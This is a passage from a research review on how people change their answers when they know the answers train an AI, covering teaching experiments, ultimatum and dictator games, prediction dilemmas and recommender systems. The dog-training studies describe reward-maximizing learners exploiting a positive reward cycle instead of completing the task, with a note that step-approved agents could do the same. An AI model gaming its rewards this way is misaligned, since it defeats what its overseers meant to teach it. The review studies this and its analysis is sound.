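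The design made the general option easy to spot. On the training screens, participants read the question "Instruct or Teach?" and an explanation that teaching gives tourists general information. Every participant also saw all three kinds of itinerary, so the experiment's purpose was not hard to guess. The results show that people can recognize general advice and choose it when it suits the learner, but not that a busy manager, asked about one customer, would think of writing a rule.

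The experiment also provides little evidence about hedging, because the guides knew the exact values and the menus had no entry for "probably" or "ask me again." It provides more evidence about exaggeration, which the guides almost always avoided even though calling spots +2 would have raised a literal tourist's average gain from 0.56 to 0.64.

### Teaching in one's own words

Teachers who write free text face difficulties that teachers choosing from a menu do not. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teachers who demonstrated a task with teachers who typed messages to the learner. When teacher and learner could see the same features of the objects, those who typed used these features to explain the task. When the two did not fully share a view of the objects, teachers struggled to establish what their words referred to and instead gave the values of single objects.

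A person can therefore want to give a general answer but lack the words for it. The retailer's overseer might want to make an exception for loyal customers, but if the assistant's data includes nothing that corresponds to loyalty, she may do better to name the customers.

Even teachers with a shared view often left out information. Many immediately pointed out the most valuable objects, pink circles, but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Demonstrations were less precise but more robust. Learners who watched them reliably learned the general pattern of values but missed finer differences, such as those between circles of different colors.

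In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) studied people teaching a filter what they personally wanted removed. The 37 participants, all non-programmers, first labeled 100 YouTube comments from political videos to give the researchers a record of what each person wanted. They then had up to 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. One learned from examples they labeled, another applied rules they wrote, and the third passed their written prompt to a language model.

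Participants generally built better filters with prompts, and built them faster. The main advantage of prompts was that they caught more of the unwanted comments; the share of removals that were correct was similar for all three tools. But prompts often stopped improving within the first five minutes, and participants found it hard to get the language model to apply their finer distinctions. Many then pasted misclassified comments into their prompts or rewrote the prompts to look like rules.

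People found different methods easiest depending on what they knew about their own wishes. Those with a clear, general preference favored prompts, while those who wanted to block a specific topic or event favored rules. People who could recognize an unwanted comment but couldn't say what was wrong with it found labeling easiest.

All 37 people knew that they were training a filter, so the study can't isolate the effect of that knowledge. But it suggests a limit on the horizon model, which assumes that the guide knows the value of every feature and only has to choose which one to mention. Someone who knows what she wants only when she sees it can't give a general answer, however many cases depend on it, so she can only supply more examples.

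### Showing a task instead of just doing it

People also teach through their actions, and researchers have compared people who are teaching this way with people who aren't. In the first of two experiments in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They asked the other group to show a partner where the reward was, and paid them according to how well the partner did after seeing their moves.

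Reaching the goal reveals where it is, but the second group, who were showing, also chose routes that revealed it sooner. If two goals lie in the same direction, a route that heads toward both for most of the way doesn't let an observer tell which one is the target until near the end. On trials where the choice of route could affect how soon the goal became clear, the showing group took the more revealing route 61% of the time, compared with 35% for people who were just doing the task. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

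The second experiment is closer to an overseer's situation. Another 60 people crossed a grid of colored tiles to reach a goal worth ten points. Each of three colors was either safe or took away two points per step, and participants knew which. All participants earned money for their own points. One group also knew that another person would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive a bonus for that person's points.

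| Average per participant | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of steps on colored tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Variety of colored tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

People who were showing wandered across the safe colors and looped back over them, as if to point out that nothing bad happened. Such a path is a mildly strategic answer, since nobody would take it for its own sake. But it isn't misleading, because a learner who copies it loses nothing, and the people who took it earned as many points as the other group.

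This finding is limited because safe tiles didn't reduce participants' scores, so participants never had to give up points to be clearer. The mushroom guides had to trade off the patch in view against later patches, and an overseer faces a similar trade-off, except under counterfactual oversight.

This experiment's design is the closest of all the teaching experiments to the missing test. Two groups were given the same grids, but only one knew that someone would learn from them and apply the lesson elsewhere. That group was also paid an extra bonus for acting on this knowledge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing from the effect of the bonus. Participants also answered with paths, which can't contain reasons or conditions.

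Ho and colleagues also fed the paths to a standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behavior. The algorithm is designed for people who are simply doing the task, but it still recovered the rewards more accurately from people who were showing it. A literal learner can evidently benefit from a person's efforts to teach even if it isn't built to account for them.

### Rewards and punishments as messages

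Ratings are a more familiar way to train AI systems than paths through a grid. A person who gives a high rating might mean it as a reward to collect as often as possible, or as a message that the action was right. These two meanings can lead a learner to behave very differently.

An owner teaching a dog to walk along a garden path into the house might give it one point for each step forward and take away half a point for each step back. If the dog takes the points as a message about which way to go, it keeps walking forward. But a dog that wants points can step back and forward again, gain half a point each time, and never go inside. Such a loop is called a positive reward cycle. An owner who meant her rewards as incentives would avoid creating one, or remove it once the dog found it.

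Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people use rewards and punishments to reinforce behavior or to communicate. In the first experiment, participants watched 24 virtual dogs each take a single step and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Of 39 participants, 36 produced at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps that returns a dog to its starting point with a net reward. For the longer loops, the researchers checked this against each participant's own view of whether a dog would accept a given mix of punishment and reward. One six-step loop, through the garden and back to the start, earned the dog an average of 1.20 on a scale where the best single response was worth 1.

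Rating isolated steps may encourage people to judge each one on its merits. Dog trainers often phase out treats as the dog improves, so a second set of experiments tested whether participants would do the same when training one dog, whose progress was scripted, over several days. After the dog had performed perfectly for two days, the six-step loop still yielded a reward of 0.67. In another version, after seven perfect days, it yielded 0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. So people cut back on rewards, but slowly, and they were still rewarding intermediate steps at the end.

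In the last three studies, each with 180 people, the learners responded to feedback. Some participants trained algorithms designed to maximize reward, while others trained algorithms that treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. People could teach the full task to the algorithms that treated feedback as evidence, but the reward maximizers learned to stay on the path and often collected rewards there instead of going inside. The results were broadly the same when the learner was a virtual child who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

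Simulated teachers could train all of the reward-maximizing learners by rewarding only the final step into the house and punishing wrong turns. But participants who watched their dog exploit the rewards for ten game days didn't reduce those rewards any more than other participants did, even though they believed their bonus depended on the dog's performance. In two of the studies, some reward-maximizing learners received slightly more reward.

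This casts some doubt on the idea that people will learn from experience how to steer a predictor. Bidders in repeated auctions may manage it, but these teachers kept to a failing strategy despite frequent feedback, a simple task and a reason to do well. They wanted to influence the learner but evidently misunderstood how it learned.

*Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* describes four later experiments that support the same conclusion. People expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred the harmless one.

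When people rate one complete response in RLHF, the model has no loop to exploit. But an agent that receives approval at each step of a long task could have the same problem if people give approval the way they did to the dogs.

### Whether a learner should assume it is being taught

In a later account, Ho, Cushman and colleagues stress that teaching by demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor is trying to convey something. Without it, a pause or a repeated movement means nothing to the observer. A pragmatic learner can therefore learn more than a literal one, but it can also read a message into behavior that has none.

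Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the danger with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose the robot initially treats both answers as equally likely. Someone who is just walking uses the grass half the time if it is allowed and never if it isn't. Someone who is teaching the robot always uses the grass if it is allowed, to show that it is.

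Now the robot sees a person keep to the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just walking, the probability that grass is forbidden rises from 50% to 67%. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it becomes certain. When that assumption is wrong and grass is allowed, the robot will still become certain half the time that grass is forbidden. The opposite mistake, treating a teacher as an ordinary walker, only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

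Milli and Dragan proved that this imbalance holds for any task in which the person and the learner want the same outcome. Their argument has three steps:

1. With a person who is teaching, the pragmatic learner does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to teaching.
2. With a literal learner, a person who is teaching does at least as well as one who isn't, because teaching means adapting to that learner.
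3. With a person who isn't teaching, the literal learner does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to ordinary behavior.

A pragmatic learner paired with a person who isn't teaching therefore can't do better than any of the other three combinations. The proof doesn't cover labelers who want different things from the system, because they don't share a payoff with it.

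They then tested both learners on the colored-tile paths from 2016. As the theory predicts, the literal learner was significantly more accurate with people who were teaching than the pragmatic learner was with people who weren't. A less expected result was that the literal learner also did slightly better than the pragmatic learner when people were teaching, although that difference wasn't significant.

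Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group didn't teach. The model of teaching fit 70.0% of the group better than the model of ordinary behavior did. In simulations where only 70% of people taught, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's barely changed. The pragmatic learner would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan couldn't identify.

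A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily help the learner. A mixture of teaching and ordinary behavior described the participants far better than either model alone, yet a pragmatic learner that used it was no more accurate. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a made-up set of nine observations. One model gives the observed behavior four times the probability that the other does, but gives the true intentions behind it a probability of 12.5%, against 14.8% for the other. It predicts the common, unambiguous actions well but gets the ambiguous ones wrong, and only the ambiguous ones require inference.

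The mushroom study suggests, in reply to Milli and Dragan, that a learner needn't decide in advance whether it is being taught. Guides tend to give instructions when their horizon is short and descriptions when it is long, so the form of the advice is evidence of how widely it should apply. A learner can consider several possible horizons, estimate how likely a guide with each one would be to give that advice, and weight its conclusions accordingly.

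In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated a guide advising a learner. When the guide considered only the patch in view but the learner assumed a longer horizon, the learner overgeneralized and did worse than one that took the advice literally. A learner that inferred the guide's horizon was more cautious and avoided this problem.

The experiment with real guides then allowed a comparison on all 2,772 pieces of advice. A tourist who knew every value would gain 1.75 per patch on average.

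| How the learner interprets the advice | Average gain per patch |
|---|---|
| Takes it literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes the guide cares only about the patch in view | 0.83 |
| Assumes a horizon of four | 0.91 |
| Knows the guide's actual horizon | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon from the advice | 0.94 |

"Literal" means different things in the two studies, so this result does not directly contradict the tile results. Milli and Dragan's literal learner infers preferences from what a person does, but assumes that the person isn't teaching. The literal tourist infers nothing from an instruction and picks at random whenever the named mushroom is missing. The closer match to Milli and Dragan's learner is the one that assumes the guide cares only about the patch in view. It scored 0.83, still well below 0.94, so allowing for the possibility of being taught did help in this task.

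The gain came entirely from instructions. Interpreting them pragmatically added an average of 0.42, because the learner could work out which features would make the named mushroom a good choice. Taking them literally could also do lasting harm. In further simulations, the tourist went on to learn from his own experience, and 57% of the instructions named a mushroom that wasn't the best kind overall. If he took an instruction to pick solid green mushrooms literally, he kept picking them even after he had reason to think spotted green ones were better.

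With descriptions, pragmatic interpretation reduced the average gain by 0.07. The pragmatic learner assumed that guides would exaggerate, so when a guide said that spots were worth 1, it gave some probability to other values. This was usually a mistake, because the guides rarely exaggerated.

The retailer's assistant could use the same cue. "Yes, pay it" suggests that the overseer is thinking of one customer, and "Pay whenever the request is less than a week late" suggests that she is thinking of many, so the assistant could apply only the second reply to other customers. If the form has only "yes" and "no" buttons, she presses "yes" in both cases, and the assistant has to guess whether she meant her answer to cover other customers.

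## Bargaining and sharing games in which choices train an algorithm

In bargaining and sharing games, players accept or reject an offer, or pick one of two ways to divide some money. Like an overseer with only "yes" and "no" buttons, they can't state a rule or add a condition, so these games provide no evidence about general or hedged answers. But a choice can cost a player real money, and researchers can measure whether she chooses differently when she knows an algorithm will learn from it.

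The ultimatum games below compare people who know they are training an AI with people who don't. In the sharing games, everyone knows about the training, and what varies is whom it affects and how much influence each person has. Two other studies, which cover people who hand a task to a machine and people who believe a machine has predicted their choice, don't compare training with no training.

### Turning down money to train an AI

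In the ultimatum game, if the responder rejects the proposed split, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people play 24 rounds of a game about splitting $10, always as the responder. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session. On every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI." The other 103 also knew about the follow-up session but were told nothing about training.

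People who were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $3 or less. They accepted offers of $4 or more about as often as the control group did.

A second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who knew they would never meet the AI they trained but other participants would. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the AI themselves (p = 0.69), and both groups rejected more than the control group. The table shows how far acceptance fell below the control group's, in standard deviations converted from the published t statistics.

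| Who would face the AI | People training it | Fall for unfair offers | Fall for fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 110 | 0.36 | no significant change |
| The participant (second experiment) | 127 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 107 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The same condition had a larger effect the second time, but the difference could be due to chance.

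In the second experiment, acceptance of fair offers fell mainly for offers of $4. Someone who wants the AI to learn to offer $5 has a reason to turn down $4, so participants may have been teaching it deliberately. But in the first experiment, the two groups accepted $4 equally often.

Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little, because the researchers paid each participant only 5% of their earnings from one randomly drawn round. If each offer amount came up equally often, a person who rejected every unfair offer gave up an average of five cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledged that small rewards may explain part of the result, since people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake.

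The control group also differed from the others in more than one way. The other groups saw a picture of a webcam on every round, which may have made them feel watched, whether or not they thought about what an AI would learn. People who feel watched may insist more on fairness. A better control group would have seen the same picture with a caption that didn't mention training.

### Deliberate teaching or a reaction to unfairness

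Kool at first gave a strategic explanation. In an article by TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, he suggested that participants in the first experiment realized it was "worth it to give up a little bit of money now" to do better in the next session. The arithmetic supports this explanation. The bonus rate was due to rise to 15% in the follow-up, so if one round again determined the bonus, an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would have earned them an extra 45 cents, much more than the five cents they gave up.

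People who trained an AI for others could expect no such benefit. They may have cared about those other players or, as Treiman and colleagues suggested, expected others to do the same for them. But the TRIADS article also describes a condition in which nobody in the study would ever encounter the AI, and people training it still rejected unfair offers at a similar rate. Neither motive explains that, unless people didn't believe what the researchers told them.

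Treiman and colleagues published five experiments in 2024, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU. Participants again changed their behavior whether or not they could benefit directly from the training. The researchers then invited them to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained an AI before kept their changed behavior.

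The researchers concluded that the change had become a habit. It is hard to explain as an attempt to teach the algorithm, since participants were no longer training it. But they may also have wanted to be consistent, or a session of rejecting low offers may have persuaded them that such offers deserve to be rejected. In that case, the later rejections sincerely reflected their new views.

Whatever the cause, persistence makes strategic answers harder to detect. If training changes a person's later choices, researchers who want to know her own view need to ask her before the training or ask different people. Suppose the retailer's overseer refuses late refunds to teach the assistant a firm deadline, and then gets into the habit of refusing them when she handles customers herself. Her training answers would then match her direct decisions, and a developer who compared them would find nothing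 wrong.

It was also hard to tell why people in the early experiments rejected low offers. Because the AI they were training would be making offers, they might have rejected low ones out of annoyance or to teach it to offer more. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) separated these motives in three experiments by having people train an AI that would respond to offers instead.

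Suppose a participant gets an offer of $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she earns $2 now and the AI learns to accept low offers, so when she later proposes a split to that AI, she can offer it $2 and keep $8. If she rejects, she earns nothing now and may have to offer the AI $5 later. Accepting earns her more both times, yet participants rejected unfair offers.

Treiman and colleagues took this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition, shaped by social norms, than on deliberation. The result is good evidence that participants were not trying to make money from what the AI learned. It is weaker evidence against deliberate teaching, because someone may want AIs to reject unfair offers and be willing to give up money to teach them to.

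The intuition account also doesn't explain why people in the control groups of the earlier experiments rejected fewer offers, since they presumably had the same intuitions about fairness. Hearing about the training must have made those intuitions stronger or easier to act on. Perhaps it reminded people that they were setting an example, or perhaps the webcam caused the difference.

Kool became more cautious about motives, telling WashU in 2024 that people "could just be taking the easy way out" by following their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

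A change to the instructions could help show whether people reject low offers to teach an AI fairness or are simply reacting to unfairness. Participants in the 2023 experiments didn't know how the AI would use their choices. Treiman and colleagues pointed out that it might learn to maximize its own earnings, to make fair offers, or even to minimize the participant's earnings. An AI that minimized the participant's earnings would learn to make the offers that people reject, since a rejection leaves them with nothing. If participants knew they were training such an AI, those deliberately teaching fairness would have to accept low offers, while those simply reacting to unfairness would keep rejecting them.

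### Thirty choices that train the thirty-first

In a dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide the money, and the receiver can't reject the division. The dictator isn't responding to an offer, so anger at an insulting one can't influence her choices.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used this game to study whether people consider those their training data will later affect. Students in Frankfurt first earned points by completing tedious tasks, so that both members of each pair had worked equally hard. The dictator then made 30 choices between two divisions of points. One option, which the researchers called selfish, gave her at least as much as the other. In an invented example, she might choose between 900 points for herself with 400 for the receiver and 700 for herself with 800 for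 the receiver.

A random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees, then used the 30 choices to predict what she would choose in a 31st game. The researchers paid both players according to that prediction. They also paid for one of the 30 choices, drawn at random. Each choice therefore mattered about as much through the prediction as directly. This resembles a horizon of two in the mushroom study, with half the weight on the present and half on the future. The stakes were much higher than in the ultimatum games, as participants earned an average of €13.17.

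The experiment shows whether the wider consequences of training matter to people who already know they are training an algorithm. It can't isolate the effect of that knowledge, because all the dictators had it. The 161 dictators fell into five groups. The last column covers only the games in which the selfish option was better for the dictator and worse for the receiver.

| What the dictator's choices affected | Dictators | Selfish choices |
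|---|---|---|
| Her own pair only | 34 | 66% |
| Her own pair and a later pair | 34 | 68% |
| As above, and she would also receive half of what the algorithm gave the later dictator | 30 | 73% |
| As above, but with a 50% chance of receiving half of the later receiver's payoff instead | 31 | 48% |
| Her own pair only, with a 50% chance that she and the receiver would swap payoffs in the 31st game | 32 | 58% |

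Telling dictators about a later pair did not significantly change their choices. However, the groups were small, and the margin of error on the two-point difference is about 12 points either way. The dictators may also have felt less responsible for the later pair's outcome because they supplied only half of the algorithm's data for that pair. The other half came from the later dictator's own choices.

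Dictators in the third group could profit from teaching the algorithm to be selfish, since they shared in the later dictator's payoff, but they didn't choose the selfish option significantly more often either. So there was no clear sign that dictators were teaching the algorithm to benefit other people or themselves.

The dictators chose selfishly less often when they did not know which side they would be on. The share of selfish choices was 25 percentage points lower in the fourth group than in the third, and the two groups differed only in the possible swap. Klockmann and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what their position in it will be.

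Some of this change is plain self-interest, because a dictator who may receive the receiver's payoff has a reason to make it larger. To estimate how much, the researchers assumed that a dictator values a division at

(1 − w) × her own payoff + w × the receiver's payoff.

The dictator's weight w could differ depending on whether she was ahead of or behind the receiver. A selfish dictator who might swap places in the later payment would act as if w were 0.1. The estimated weight was higher in the fourth group than in the third, by 0.16 when the dictator was ahead and by 0.29 when she was behind. Given the standard errors, only the 0.29 difference is clearly larger than self-interest would predict.

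The fifth group is a check on whether dictators cared about the later pair at all, because no later pair depended on them. These dictators had a stronger selfish reason to be generous than the fourth group did, since a swap would affect more of their earnings, yet they made more selfish choices (58% against 48%). This is the best evidence that concern for later participants played a part, but it is weak. The p-value was 0.04 in these games and 0.08 across all 30, and neither difference was significant at the 5% level after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

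Dictators in the fourth group also took 41% longer to make each choice than those in the third (13.9 seconds against 9.9). That looks more like deliberation than intuition. But dictators in the second group, who had no financial stake in the later pair, took 11.9 seconds, so some of the gap may come from the third group hurrying.

The retailer's overseer knows she is on the seller's side of the transaction. If she resembles the Frankfurt students, telling her that thousands of future customers depend on her answer may have little effect unless she can imagine being one of them.

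### Less influence and more selfish choices

In the averaging models described earlier, people with less influence on a predictor have less to gain from misreporting. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) measured how people's choices change when their influence shrinks.

Other treatments used the same 30 choices and the same 31st game but changed whose choices trained the algorithm. In one, the algorithm trained on the dictator's choices and those of 99 earlier dictators, so she supplied 1% of the data. In another, she and a dictator from an earlier pair each supplied half the data, and the algorithm's decision affected both pairs. The final column again covers games in which the players' interests conflicted.

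| Treatment | Her share of the data behind her own pair's 31st payoff | Her share of the data behind another pair's | Dictators | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole trainer | 100% | none | 34 | 66% |
| One of 100 | 1% | none | 29 | 80% |
| One of two | 50% | 50% | 34 | 80% |
| Sole trainer for another pair | none | 100% | 30 | 69% |

Dictators who trained the algorithm with others chose the selfish option about 14 percentage points more often than those who trained it alone (p = 0.02 with 100 trainers and p = 0.01 with two). In the model of how dictators weighed their own points against the receiver's, a sole trainer who was ahead of the receiver would give up one point if the receiver gained about one and a half, while one of 100 trainers would do so only if the receiver gained about three.

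Pooling the data makes the dictator less responsible for what the algorithm does and makes her future pay depend less on how she trains it. Either change could affect her choices. Klockmann and colleagues thought, for example, that dictators might take more for themselves now to make up for their reduced influence on the 31st payoff.

The treatment in the last row tests whether money or responsibility explains the selfish choices. The dictator was the only person training an algorithm, but it set the payoffs of two strangers, and someone else's choices determined her own 31st payoff. She therefore had no financial reason to train the algorithm one way or another, much like a dictator who was one of 100, but she was fully responsible for the outcome, like a sole trainer. She should have behaved like one of 100 if money was the explanation, and like a sole trainer if responsibility was.

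She behaved like a sole trainer. The two groups' shares of selfish choices, 66% and 69%, were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.69). More importantly, the share in the group of 100 was 12 points higher, just over two standard errors. This supports an explanation based on responsibility, but with about 30 people in each group, the evidence isn't overwhelming.

The other 2022 experiment gives some extra evidence that the baseline isn't a fluke. Both papers use the same 34 sole trainers, so an unusually generous group could have distorted the comparison. But the dictators who also trained an algorithm for a later pair were different people with full control over their own pair's outcome, and they chose the selfish option 68% of the time.

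In the published version (*European Economic Review*, 2025), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval also attribute the effect to diffused responsibility and rule out incentives as the cause. They describe large pools of data as an excuse for selfish behavior.

Sharing the training with one other person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99. Similarly, the guides in the mushroom study changed most when the number of unseen patches went from zero to one. In both cases, people seem to have responded more to whether there were any other trainers or unseen patches than to how many there were. A model in which pivotality has a smooth effect would then mispredict how people behave, and a developer who cut a labeling team from 40 to 20 might see no change in how responsible its members felt.

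It is harder to tell whether less influence made people more selfish or more influence made them more generous. Calling pooling an "excuse" suggests that sole trainers showed their normal preferences and that pooling let people depart from them. But perhaps people are normally selfish in 80% of these games and become more generous when they alone train an algorithm. Distinguishing these accounts would require a group of dictators whose choices trained nothing. Klockmann and colleagues had no such group because they were studying pivotality among people who all knew about the training.

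If the first account is right, pooling distorts an overseer's answers, and giving her sole control would reveal what she really prefers. If the second is right, sole control distorts her answers, and the pooled ones are closer to what she would do if no algorithm were learning from her.

After dictators made their choices, the researchers also asked them to guess what an algorithm trained by other people would do in three sample games. Among dictators who alone trained an algorithm for another pair, each additional selfish guess was associated with a 14-point increase in their own selfish choices. Among those who were one of 100 trainers, the increase was 5 points and not significant. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people with little influence don't need to believe others are selfish to justify being selfish themselves. But the difference between the two increases could be due to chance,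 and people often assume that others think as they do, which would produce the same correlation even if no one were looking for a justification.

Klockmann and colleagues recommend making people who train algorithms explicitly responsible for the results, and reminding them that each decision counts even when it is one of many. The advice seems reasonable for employees whose everyday decisions become training data, such as a loan officer who can favor the bank over the customer. Whether it applies to paid labelers is less clear, because they rarely lose money by preferring the more considerate of two responses. Labelers who feel less responsible might become careless rather than selfish, and the dictator game can't measure carelessness.

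### Delegation and prediction without training

A person who delegates a task to a machine also gives up some direct responsibility for the result. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied cheating when people instruct a machine by choosing its training data, rules or goals. Someone who picks training data to make a machine cheat is shaping what it learns, but she is doing so to choose how it will act for her. She is not answering a case that she might have answered differently if nothing were learning from her. The study is therefore evidence of how willing people are to have a machine act dishonestly, and only indirect evidence of whether they answer differently when their answers train a machine.

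A prediction can affect people even when they give the machine no instructions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* adapts Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about choosing when someone may already have predicted your choice. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. They knew the contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes would always earn them $1 more than taking only the second.

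In the first study, 41% of 100 people gave up the certain dollar and took only the second box. When a random wheel set the contents instead, 26% of another 100 did. In a second study, with 601 people, the figures were 42% to 45% with an AI and 15% with a random process. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. No AI predicted anyone's choice, so the effect came entirely from what people believed.

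Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, though they had no information about it. At that accuracy, even someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should expect to earn more by taking both boxes. If the AI is right 62% of the time whichever option she takes, taking both earns an average of $2.14, while taking only the second earns $1.86. Giving up the dollar earns more only if the accuracy exceeds two-thirds. People who took one box also rated the AI about as accurate as people who took both, so belief in its accuracy can't fully explain their choice.

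An AI that learns from someone's choices can presumably also predict them, so some of the extra rejections in the ultimatum game may have been a reaction to being predicted rather than an attempt to teach it.

People also react this way to human predictors. In a third study, 303 people read three everyday versions of the dilemma, such as a decision about a job interview. They gave up the sure benefit in 27% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. A retailer's overseer might therefore react much the same way to a colleague trying to anticipate her decisions.

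In the five-round study, participants saw the result of each round. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so the second box was always empty. People in this group chose it alone less and less often, though 31% still did so in the last round. They may simply have learned from disappointing results, so the first two studies are better evidence that prediction itself changes behavior. Across both groups, the accuracy of the predictions rose from 51% to 59% over the five rounds. The predictor stayed the same and the rise came from changes in people's choices, but a developer who looked only at the accuracy figures would conclude that the predictor was improving.

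## How users of recommender systems and chatbots train them on purpose

Recommender systems, which choose the next video, song or product to show each user, are the largest setting in which ordinary people know that their behavior trains a predictor. In the bargaining and sharing games, researchers had to tell people that an algorithm was learning from them, but TikTok users can work this out themselves when they watch one cooking video and the app shows them ten more.

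Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish naive users from strategic ones. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way she enjoys most. A strategic user also considers how her response will affect later recommendations. Let U(z, b) be what she gets out of item z if she responds with behavior b, such as watching to the end. The naive user picks the b with the highest U(z, b). The strategic user tries to maximize the expected total over all T items she will see,

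U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + ... + U(z_T, b_T),

where later items depend on how she responded to earlier ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user would get one point of enjoyment from a cat video. She believes that watching it will fill her next ten slots with cat videos worth 0.2 points each, instead of a mix of videos worth 0.5 each. She would gain one point now but lose three later, so if she is strategic, she skips the video even though she would have liked it.

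Cen and colleagues ran an experiment that varied what users believed about the algorithm and how many recommendations were still to come. A naive user would behave the same way in every condition.

### An experiment with a music player

The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They excluded those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random regardless of what they did, so differences in behavior couldn't come from differences in the music.

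At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the study was testing an algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend music at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. The first session was a warm-up. Before the second, the researchers also randomly divided participants into three groups. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the third got no information about how it learned.

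| Group | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected recommendations (compared with those who didn't) | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| Told that likes and dislikes count more (compared with no information) | +2.9 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Told that listening time counts more (compared with no information) | −3.0 | no significant change | no significant change |

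According to the abstract, people who were told about likes used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as people who were told about listening time. The averages in the results section, 11.7 and 6.4, give a ratio of 1.8.

People who expected recommendations also spent roughly a fifth to a quarter less time on each song. Information about the algorithm had no clear effect on average listening time. People told that listening time mattered seemed to vary it more from song to song, as they would if they stayed longer on favorites and quickly left the rest, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

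Everyone in the experiment knew that someone would learn from their behavior. The two halves differed in whether participants would get anything in return and in how much one person's behavior could matter, since a single listener has little effect on an estimate of what the whole population likes. The results are therefore better evidence about how people respond to having a stake in a predictor, and influence over it, than about the effect of knowing that one exists.

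The extra likes may also have been sincere. The researchers had no separate record of what people thought of the songs, so the experiment shows that people gave more feedback when they stood to benefit, but not that they misreported their tastes.

The evidence of misreporting comes from a follow-up survey question about whether people ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so on real platforms, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough, partly because the question included examples of such behavior, which may have prompted people to agree. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the standard deviation of the 47% figure was 19 percentage points, apparently because the results varied so much between sessions.

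The individual answers are more informative, because they show people strategically giving feedback that doesn't match what they enjoy. One participant hated a Blink-182 song that came up in the experiment but gave it a like to get more punk. Others said they hold back a like from a song they enjoy so their feed doesn't fill up with the same artist.

### Whether participants were just being obliging

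People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want. Someone who has just read that an algorithm uses likes could take this as a request to press the like button. Cen and colleagues argue that such compliance can't be the main explanation, but their reasons are weaker than they suggest.

The researchers point out that each person read only one of the two study descriptions and so couldn't easily guess the comparison. But someone who reads that researchers are testing an algorithm that learns from her interactions may interact more to help with the test, even if she doesn't know what they are comparing.

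They also note changes in behavior that the instructions never mentioned. For example, people told about listening time pressed "like" and "dislike" less often. A participant trying to please the researchers might do the same, reasoning that if they care about time, they care less about buttons. People told about likes also varied their listening time less, but this is one of the differences that were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

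Finally, Cen and colleagues point out that the promise of recommendations led people under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips, compared with 1.3 more among older people, who relied more on likes and other clicks. They doubt that obedience would vary with age like this, but it could if younger and older people have different ideas about how to help a music app learn.

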